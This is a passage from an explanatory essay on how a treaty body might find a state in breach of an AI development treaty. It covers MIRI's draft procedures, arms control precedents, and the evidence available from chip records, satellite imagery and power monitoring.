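# Due process and standards of evidence before declaring a state in breach of an AI treaty

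## What it means to declare a state in breach

A treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would oblige its member states to keep certain computing projects below an agreed size and to let others check that they had. Sooner or later one member would suspect another of cheating, and a treaty body would have to decide whether the suspicion was right, usually on incomplete evidence. A finding of breach is the body's formal decision that the state has not met its obligations. Due process means the rules for reaching a decision. They cover what counts as evidence, how much of it is enough, what the accused state may see and answer, and who votes.

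Suppose an AI treaty requires every member to register its large data centres. Satellite images show an unregistered, windowless building in one member state, with a new substation that can deliver about 30 megawatts. Another member asks what the building is, and the host government replies that it is a telecoms site.

The claim that the building houses telecoms equipment may be true, since such equipment also runs around the clock and needs cooling. It may be half true, if the telecoms company rents out floor space and has never asked what its tenants do there, or it may be a lie. Satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. Smaller data centres start to look like any other building. But even at 30 megawatts, the images can't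 show which of the three explanations is correct.

### What a treaty would limit, and why

Proponents of these treaties disagree about which danger matters most. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that published a draft treaty in November 2025, thinks that building superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes a coordination problem in which no state gains from a machine that escapes control, but none wants to fall behind its rivals. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives a longer list of risks that might lead states to sign, including engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence, and unemployment. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reported that in July 2026, more than 1,300 developers and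 corporate leaders working on the most advanced AI also warned that they might be close to automating AI research.

Most proposals target hardware because software is hard to count. AI chips are processors built for the enormous amount of parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Only a few companies can make them, which makes them easier for a treaty to regulate. Proposals usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, abbreviated FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with the speed of the chips, which is measured in operations per second.

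MIRI's draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is strict, since by 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, so the 30-megawatt building in the example could power about 30,000. Each performs around 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Together they would pass 10^24 FLOP in roughly a day, with no change to the building visible from orbit.

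Some proposals would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names computing power, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress, and a cap on computing power alone becomes weaker as better algorithms do more with less of it. Certain research would also make compliance harder to check. If someone works out how to train a large model across many small, scattered sites, looking for large buildings will no longer help much.

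No treaty of this kind is in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June to a legally binding international treaty on AI, but that treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on training runs. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) calls for governments to agree on firm prohibitions by the end of 2026. Governments have so far produced weaker documents. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers of twenty states and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "enable verification". Nine governments and nine companies then signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which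 covers model evaluation, incident reporting and channels for whistleblowers but sets no caps.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a cap, signed neither text. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when their presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control. A day later Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

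### Monitoring, assessment, judgment, enforcement

Practical experience of finding states in breach therefore comes from older treaties, mostly on nuclear and chemical weapons. People who work on those treaties separate several tasks that are ordinarily lumped together as "catching" a cheater.

Monitoring is gathering data, such as satellite images, power company records and inspectors' notes. Assessment is working out what the data mean, for example how many chips a substation would power, whether the cooling units suit a telephone exchange, and whether customs records show chips that can no longer be traced. States then make a political judgment about whether the conduct breaks an obligation. Enforcement comes after that, when they decide what to do about it.

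In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft, a retired US State Department official and former deputy director of the agency that ran American arms inspections, distinguishes monitoring from verification. He defines monitoring as the collection of data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgment, "made at the political level", on whether a party is complying. He concedes that people often use "verification" for both. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, uses the word for the whole process of gathering and analysing information to reach a judgment. So when a minister announces that a violation has been "verified", the word may refer to what inspectors saw or to a decision by governments.

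Under the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspection teams could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft's reasons are that this made visits less confrontational, and that a judgment that a state has violated the treaty may need information from many sources, while inspectors see only one place at one time.

A finding of breach can depend on questions that better monitoring cannot settle. Parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe disagreed over how to distinguish an ambulance from an armoured combat vehicle, and better photographs would not have resolved the dispute. In the telecoms case, everyone might agree that the building holds 5,000 AI chips belonging to a tenant but disagree on whether the treaty counts a tenant's chips as part of a registrable data centre. Ifft also warns against the word "capability". Any country with a developed pharmaceutical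 industry has the capability to make biological weapons, but that alone breaches no treaty. Similarly, having a building that could host a prohibited training run is a breach only if the treaty prohibits unregistered capacity as well as the run.

How far experts should go towards judging compliance is disputed. The United States has generally held that international organisations should not make compliance judgments. Ifft disagrees, because these organisations have the expertise and their member states created them for this work. He also makes the fair point that governments cannot tell them not to make judgments and then blame them for not finding a state in breach.

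### The bodies that decide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check whether states declare their nuclear material and keep it out of weapons. Its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether a state is in "non-compliance", the agency's term for breach. The Board can report a case to the UN Security Council.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans these weapons. Its technical staff conduct inspections, and an Executive Council of member states considers concerns about compliance. The conference of all member states brings especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

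The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which are permanent and have a veto. It can impose sanctions and authorise force. Its decisions bind states, while Ifft notes that those of the IAEA and OPCW bodies do not.

In all three, the people who vote represent governments. Most cases never reach a vote. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe a process in which technical staff raise small matters directly with the state, while the head of the organisation or another member raises larger ones. An inspection may follow, and going to the UN is the last step. The handbook also distinguishes a suspicion from an allegation, and both from a finding. A foreign minister who shows pictures of the telecoms building at a press conference is making an allegation, however good the pictures are.

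A finding does not guarantee enforcement either. In 2003 the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council and the General Assembly for non-compliance and because the agency could not verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons. When Ifft wrote, apparently in 2005, neither body had acted.

### How serious a breach

Ifft sorts violations by how much they matter. Many are technical or unintentional, such as a missed deadline, wrong figures in a declaration, an unpaid contribution, or a commander's misunderstanding of the rules. Some have little substance but become political because the press or a parliament takes them up. A few have military significance and could upset the balance between states. UNIDIR and VERTIC want a compliance process to establish intention as well. Intention is separate from significance, since a state can do serious damage by accident or break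 a trivial rule on purpose.

The same satellite image of a building can be consistent with a minor breach or a grave one. If the owner filled in the wrong form, the state has committed a technical lapse that a letter should fix. If the military is training a model there far above the cap, the breach is as serious as a breach of such a treaty can be.

Lapses are too common for each one to end in a public finding. Ifft observes that a zero-tolerance policy would catch many countries, including the United States. He also opposes ignoring lapses, because small violations that pass without comment make larger ones easier, and he suggests more "name and shame". When a state may have a serious compliance problem, he prefers to start with quiet clarification and, in some cases, a settlement like those in civil lawsuits, where a party stops the conduct without admitting guilt.

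International law calls the gravest cases "material breaches". Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty that governs other treaties, defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of any provision "essential to the accomplishment" (as quoted by Ifft) of the treaty's purpose. A material breach can give the other parties grounds to suspend or end the treaty.

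The definition depends on the importance of the provision, not on the size of the violation or the motive for it. That fits poorly with Ifft's sorting. A university laboratory that exceeds a training cap by five percent through a bookkeeping error has broken a provision that is surely essential, yet hardly anyone would want to dissolve a treaty over it. The duty to register buildings poses the opposite problem. It looks like paperwork, and an accused government would describe it that way, but the cap is close to unenforceable if states can leave buildings off the register. Drafters could settle in advance which provisions count as essential, rather than leave states to argue about it during a crisis.

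### Two ways to be wrong

A treaty body that has to decide about the telecoms building can make two mistakes. A false accusation is a finding or public charge of breach against a state that complied. A missed violation is a real breach that the body fails to detect or declare.

Arms control has produced both false alarms and real violations that were explained away. Ifft recalls Cold War enforcers who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. In the same years, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in violation of the treaty on missile defences, and said it was for tracking objects in space. When anthrax escaped from an illegal weapons facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed infected meat. Some people in the West accepted these explanations, and Moscow eventually admitted both violations. The Krasnoyarsk case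 closely resembles that of the telecoms site, because the radar was a big, visible structure with a plausible but false civilian explanation.

A false accusation harms the accused state first. That state may face sanctions or lose access to chips, and MIRI's draft allows, as a last resort, targeted military action against facilities that are developing superintelligence. In an extreme precedent, a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that nobody later found. A false accusation also gives other members less reason to stay in the treaty. Inspection lets a state show that it complies, but this benefit shrinks if a state can comply, show it and still be punished. Governments will also be slower to believe the inspectors next time.

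A missed violation harms the states that kept their word, because they gave up AI development that a rival carried on in secret. If the proponents of these treaties are right about the danger, it also harms countries that never signed. Wrongly clearing a cheater is worse than overlooking it, since the cheater can cite the result to anyone who asks. Ifft therefore advises caution in certifying that a state complies. An organisation may know enough to call a state non-compliant, but it can rarely know that it has visited every relevant site. He also recognises that without some limit on this caution, no case would ever close.

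How to weigh false accusations against missed violations depends a good deal on what one believes about AI. Someone who thinks a single secret training run could end in human extinction will accept quite a few false accusations to prevent it, but someone who expects the cheater to gain a few months of commercial advantage will not, especially if the response might include missile strikes. UNIDIR and VERTIC say that how certain a system aims to be of detecting a violation depends on how dangerous the parties consider that violation. They add that detection should come early enough to allow a response, which is difficult when the violation may take a day.

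According to the handbook, some missed violations are tolerable because deterrence does not require perfect detection. A government considering a hidden data centre cannot be sure whether, or for how long, it will stay hidden, though this uncertainty deters only governments that mind being caught.

Given the same evidence, a treaty body that demands more certainty before it makes a finding will accuse fewer innocent states but miss more guilty ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. If a suspect building might contain only telephone equipment, for example, the obvious way to get better evidence is to send inspectors inside.

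## What draft AI treaties say about accusing a state

MIRI's draft is the most detailed proposal for what should happen once one state suspects another of a breach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They offer it as an example for governments to negotiate over and call its numbers guesses. When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

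The draft would set up an Executive Council to take political decisions, initially with only two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would collect states' declarations, monitor data centres and coordinate inspections under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint and could recall. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council would act by consensus, so both initial members would have to agree.

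An accuser would have less to prove under this draft than one might expect, because it bans any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are a tiny fraction of what a 30-megawatt building could hold. If the supposed telecoms site contains 5,000 undeclared AI chips, its host state has broken the agreement whatever the chips are doing, so the accuser does not need to reconstruct a training run.

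### From suspicion to inspection

The first information about a suspected breach would probably come from a government's own spies and satellites, or from a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body its own intelligence service, arguing that this would be unprecedented and that states have every reason to watch each other anyway. Article X of the draft instead forbids states to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and requires states to offer whistleblowers asylum.

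A state with a concern can then use Article XI, on disputes. It notifies the suspected state, the Director-General and the Council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify the matter. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and shortened the deadline because digital developments spread quickly. They suspect that even five days may be too long. At about a day per run, the 30-megawatt building could reach the training cap five times before the clarification was due.

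If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Council. The Council may hold closed technical sessions, have the technical body compile documents, or approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Article X also lets a state request such an inspection without first using the clarification procedure. The request must rest on "credible information about dangerous AI activities", and both Council members must approve it.

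The host state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another state may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave. In a day the host could wipe a lot of logs, but it would struggle to truck out several thousand chips unseen. Both the host and the accuser must accept the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of approved people ready. The inspectors give the Council only information relevant to the agreement.

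No state has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. Scher and colleagues give no reason for choosing 20, and there may not be a technical one. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a year a complete nuclear test ban should allow. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could help identify tests, but they could also spy. Each government's number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a seismologist, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), published on the defence website War on the Rocks. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

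### The Council's finding

After the clarification and any inspection, the Council can determine that a violation took place. It may then require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures up to and including military force. The article doesn't tie the response to the seriousness of the breach, so the same options apply to a late report and a secret training run.

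Some cases seem to skip the clarification stage. Article X refers complaints about the mistreatment of whistleblowers to the paragraph on findings and penalties, rather than to the earlier one that gives the accused state five days to explain. That may just be loose drafting, but it leaves unclear whether a government accused of jailing a whistleblower would get those five days.

Scher and colleagues also hope the short deadlines will make the procedure fast enough that states wait for a ruling before resorting to force. But the deadlines bind only the accused state. The Council has no deadline for approving an inspection or deciding whether a violation occurred, so a state could wait a very long time for a ruling.

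### Force before any finding

Article XII of the draft lets a single member state take Protective Actions, without having to wait, where there is "credible evidence" that another state is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The acting state may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them in a military strike.

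Under the article, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", the state should first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article's examples do not include a request for clarification or a challenge inspection, the two steps most likely to reveal a mistake. The exception for time-sensitive situations is also very wide, because a violation can happen within a day.

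A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The other members, apparently including the one under attack, promise in advance not to retaliate against "measured" actions. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise the attacker like any other violator if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. The attacked state can also file a complaint under Article XI, since the disputes procedure covers misuse of Protective Actions. Neither Article XI nor the article on Protective Actions provides for compensation if the accusation is false.

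Similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues state it openly because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think it works better when governments know what to expect. Stating it also lets them attach conditions, including a ban on using such force as a pretext for annexation or regime change. They point out that no text can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires. The precedents they cite for using force include the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

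The draft treaty's conditions for acting against a suspected state are weakest where an innocent state would need them. The draft justifies such action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, even if its critics are right about what it will lead to. Still, a government that believed a rival was days from building superintelligence would not check the treaty before acting.

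The requirement that the activity be "aimed at" superintelligence gives an accused state little protection, because under Article II any AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to have that aim. The accuser would not have to show intent in such cases. The assumption would cover even a university laboratory that broke the rule through a bookkeeping error, and neither Article II nor the disputes procedure gives the laboratory's government a way to rebut it. The tests of necessity and proportionality would still apply, but the state planning the attack would apply them itself.

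### How much evidence is "credible"?

Articles X and XII both depend on the word "credible", but neither they nor the definitions in Article II explain it. Credible evidence might include an anonymous tip with a plausible floor plan, a satellite image of a substation, or an intelligence assessment that convinces the United States but not China.

The draft uses this one adjective as the threshold both for sending inspectors and for sending bombers, but it sets no threshold for a formal finding. Article XI has no standard of proof (how sure the Council must be before it may find a violation) and no burden of proof (which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question). Two Council members could disagree about the same file simply because one wants near certainty and the other accepts "probably".

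Treaties can leave such details to annexes. This draft does so for the exact definition of AI chips and the monitoring of approved training runs, among other things, but not in Articles X to XII. The technical body may set standards for how states monitor each other, and these might become standards of evidence, though either Council member could veto them.

The draft sets a much clearer rule for cases of doubt at declared data centres. If the technical body judges that it cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are being used, the operator must switch them off. Nobody has to make an accusation, and a false alarm means losing some computing time. The articles on inspections and disputes contain no comparable rule for undeclared sites.

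### Who sees the evidence and who judges

A member state under suspicion has the right to hear of the concern and the chance to explain itself, but no right to see the evidence. Article XI requires the Council to provide "appropriate information in its possession" but doesn't specify who receives it. The Council may also invite other states to its deliberations and show them sensitive material. So the government that hosts the telecoms building might have five days to answer a charge based on a photograph it hasn't seen.

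The United States and China would be far better placed if accused, because the technical body must give both of them, unfiltered, all the information it receives that bears on compliance.

Article X creates a problem for sources. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a secret data centre to the technical body. One paragraph requires the body to protect the engineer's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to withhold nothing relevant from the Chinese government. An American intelligence agency would have a similar worry about handing over pictures that reveal what its satellites can see. The draft also lets whistleblowers go directly to a foreign government, and a prudent whistleblower probably would. The evidence would then be held by a rival state, which has its own reasons for believing it or making it public.

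Who judges the accusation is an even bigger problem. If the United States suspects China, or the reverse, the accused sits on the Council and can refuse the inspection. It can presumably block the finding too, since the general consensus rule has no exception for an accused member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

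Blocking a finding would still leave the accused state exposed, because its accuser could act under Article XII without anyone's consent. A veto could even make force more likely by preventing an inspection that might have shown the suspicion to be wrong. The review after a strike could also be blocked, because the state that launched the strike would have to agree that it had acted wrongly. These problems are worst in a dispute between the two countries with the most advanced AI, which is the dispute the agreement most needs to handle well.

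Smaller states face the opposite danger, because no other government has a vote if the United States and China agree that a smaller state has cheated. States outside the agreement have even less protection, since Article XII applies to them but the clarification procedure does not.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on practical grounds. They argue that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that a body with few members can act quickly. They also leave room for the Council to grow. All of this may be true, and even a well-designed court would protect nobody if neither country joined it. But these reasons concern how to get the agreement signed, and they do little to show that the Council would judge accusations fairly.

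### What other proposals offer

A different version of the draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the Executive Council fifteen members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected by region. Each has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority decides most matters, including whether to approve a challenge inspection, so the other members could outvote the United States or China.

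This version also handles evidence differently. The treaty's agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that a run violates the treaty. It must then give all parties enough information "to determine whether a violation occurred". That would include the accused state, but only after the agency had reached its own conclusion. The writers admit that they are "not well-versed in international law", but on this point their text is fairer than the more detailed draft. It is unclear whether either superpower would accept being outvoted.

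An earlier and much shorter draft treaty, also built around a cap of 10^24 FLOP, leaves disputes almost entirely to the states involved, which are to consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. States promise to negotiate later about independent investigators and an international agency, and they must report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The draft sets no deadline for answering an accusation, no standard of proof and no procedure for finding a state in breach.

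*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced through national agencies, corporate oversight and a treaty. In *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critic finds the plan's logic clear-headed but objects that it mostly leaves aside the messier questions of political enforcement and incentives. Those questions include what a government would do if a powerful neighbour denied breaking the moratorium.

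Some proposals would reduce the need for accusations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Because a pause depends on a judgment about risk, the institutes could order one without finding that anybody had broken a rule. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also say that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Good audit records would help an honest state clear itself. They would help less in a case like the telecoms building, where the question is whether something exists that auditors haven't been told about.

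For disputes that remain, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the World Trade Organization, whose members can bring complaints to a binding, rule-based process. The panellists who hear a trade case normally come from countries outside the dispute, a rule that would keep the accuser and the accused from judging an AI case. But trade cases usually take many months, and the losing side can change its tariffs afterwards. An AI treaty body might have only days to decide, and it could not undo a training run that had already produced a dangerous model.

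## What evidence of an AI violation would look like

None of these drafts defines good evidence of a breach, so a treaty body would have to judge whatever evidence it could get. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four sources: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to its own use, and whistleblower protection. Only a whistleblower would help much with the telecoms building, because the other three work only at sites that inspectors already know about and can enter.

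### Why AI is harder to trace than uranium

Enriching uranium scatters microscopic particles of it. An inspector can wipe a bench with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which measures the mix of isotopes (atoms of one element with different weights) to work out how enriched the uranium was, sometimes years later. Chips carry no such trace of how they were used. The same chips can train a prohibited model or answer customers' questions, and they look the same after a year of either.

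A model is a set of files that its owner can quickly copy, or delete along with the logs. Chips are physical objects, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that manufacturers make millions of them a year, and that they are easy to move and have many civilian uses.

Prohibited research would leave even less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of them, and MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16 without supervision. The same paper estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide matter for frontier research, so a single secret project might employ very few. If AI systems take over most of the research, even fewer people will be able to notice it or talk about it. But many ideas that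 work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the large experiments are easier to detect.

### Chip records

A treaty body should start with the chips, because so few companies make them. It could add up the chips sold into a country, subtract those that later left, and compare the result with the country's declaration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a similar census of existing chips, using makers' records and any government registers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would add a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip, and audit it at random. The last recorded holder would have to account for any missing chip.

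A sales record shows that somebody bought a chip on a certain date, but investigators have to infer where the chip is now and what it is doing. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Many of these are presumably in ordinary businesses that nobody has listed yet. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of all chips to particular buildings, although it looked only for large ones.

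Paper trails also get worse as chips change hands. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how chips pass from a few large distributors to a scattered network of small resellers. They rate physical inspection as high in effectiveness and document checks as low, since people can forge documents. Even physical inspection can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that were already gone. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to read the equipment's serial numbers and check that it runs.

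### A shortfall of three percent

Suppose sales records show that companies in one country bought the equivalent of a million H100 chips, but inspectors can find only 970,000. The missing 30,000 would just about fill the telecoms building.

Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample, though explaining why they were missing would take much longer. If 3 percent of the chips on a register are missing and inspectors ask to see 100 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent.

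Breakage could account for the whole shortfall. If 1 percent of chips fail permanently each year, three years of ordinary use would produce a gap of about this size. The obvious check is to ask for the failed chips, or for the manufacturer's records of returned chips, and match the serial numbers. Genuine failures should also be spread over many sites and months, so 30,000 chips that all failed in one warehouse in March would need another explanation. Warranty replacements can also create a gap on paper, because the sales records may list both the original chip and its replacement when only one still exists.

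Clerical error is just as plausible. A shipment may have been at sea on the day of the count, or a clerk may have entered an order twice. If the seller and the owner convert newer chips into H100-equivalents at rates 3 percent apart, that alone could explain the whole gap, with no chips missing. The way to check is to compare the two lists by serial number instead of comparing totals. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so some sites should have more chips than their records show.

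A company may also have resold its chips lawfully, perhaps to a buyer abroad. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export records capture cumulative shipments rather than current stocks, so a register that relied on them would keep counting a chip in the country where it first arrived. An invoice from the buyer would help, but locating the chips would be better evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, which require an owner to send in chips at short notice. They also describe checking a chip's location remotely by timing how long it takes to answer trusted servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server. This works only if the chip is installed and switched on.

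If the missing chips had been diverted to a secret site, inspectors would still find the same 970,000 chips, and the paperwork would probably point to one of the innocent causes. Inspectors would begin to suspect diversion when those explanations failed, for example because the supposed buyer had never received anything, or because the missing serial numbers all came from the same few orders. The only direct proof would be to find some of the missing chips running at an undeclared site.

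The missing chips would probably have several explanations. Suppose inspectors trace 15,000 to breakage, 8,000 to bookkeeping errors and 5,000 to a buyer abroad. The remaining 2,000, or 0.2 percent of the stock, could still reach MIRI's training cap in about two weeks. But an honest, careless country might well have that many unexplained chips too, since its government can't produce chips that were thrown away.

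### Buildings seen from outside

Satellite images show the outside of a building and whatever stands around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's researchers count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power a site uses, then use that figure to estimate its computing capacity. Each step adds some error, and an estimate of capacity doesn't show whether the chips are training anything.

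The 10-megawatt limit for reliable detection rests on one small test. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an automated classifier identified every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They attribute the importance of size to cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres and may need a bank of cooling towers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so towers beside a small building look unusual. At 1 megawatt, the operator can use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have.

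Infrared images can also measure heat, but this mostly confirms the power estimate, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, whatever it computes.

Electricity records can reveal smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw around 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households. That makes a private home an unlikely site, but about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Parshall narrows these down by how steady their demand is. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half of their peak, while chips in constant use keep the average close to the peak.

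The number of innocent buildings with the same profile is uncertain. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had an average load above 90 percent of their peak. If that share held for all 492,000 American buildings of this size, roughly 3,700 would fit the profile. A nationally representative model that Parshall also consulted puts the number at about eight. The metered buildings were not a representative sample, so the true number may be closer to the lower figure, but a treaty body would want to know which is right before it sent out inspectors. Buildings that use power steadily include cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

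Utilities have used such methods for years. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount on customers' meters, and found cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, many using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The company cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This suggests that power monitoring could help detect hidden AI clusters, though an unexplained load may have another cause, such as cannabis growing.

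Where a suspect site shares a meter with a larger customer, the records can only shorten the list of places to visit. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is comparable to the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes each year. Suppliers' documents might shorten the list further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that these documents could reveal where the components went. An invoice for telephone switching equipment would support the host government's account of the telecoms building, though it wouldn't rule out a tenant with AI chips next door.

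### Measurements inside declared data centres

At a declared site, the treaty body knows about the chips but has to find out what they are being used for. The operator's logs are the easiest evidence to get. They show what the operator's software recorded, but the verifier has to infer that the record is true and complete. A gap may mean that someone deleted evidence, that a disk failed, or that the company routinely clears old files. Chips also have their own sensors, but the operator's software reads them and could misreport the result, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

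Gargiulo and Kulp's alternative is a sensor that belongs to the inspectors. They clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier then had to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and from non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not seen before. When they disguised training as inference, the hardest of their four disguises cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. An extra rule raised it to at least 98 percent. The 97 percent accuracy figure counts both missed training and false alarms as errors, so it does not give the risk of a false accusation.

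Few governments would allow a foreign sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a method that uses one power meter for a whole site. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then exchange results, and their power use drops during the exchange. The method looks for the resulting pulse, which repeats about once a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

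A day contains 288 such recordings, so a false alarm rate of one percent would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that complied perfectly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested a rule that accumulates evidence over a day. It raised an alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days and still caught 87 percent of the runs that used their most effective disguise. All of these numbers depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre, and the team had no measurements from one to compare it with.

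The meter "detects a periodic schedule, not training itself". A batch of permitted inference jobs can produce a similar pattern, and so can a chip's power management. Training below the treaty's threshold would also set off the meter. An alarm is a good reason to ask the operator what was running at the time, and an honest operator should often have an answer.

Another approach is to record the permitted work first, then flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one chip running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip in a 30,000-chip data centre had its own monitor and each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 80,000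 a day.

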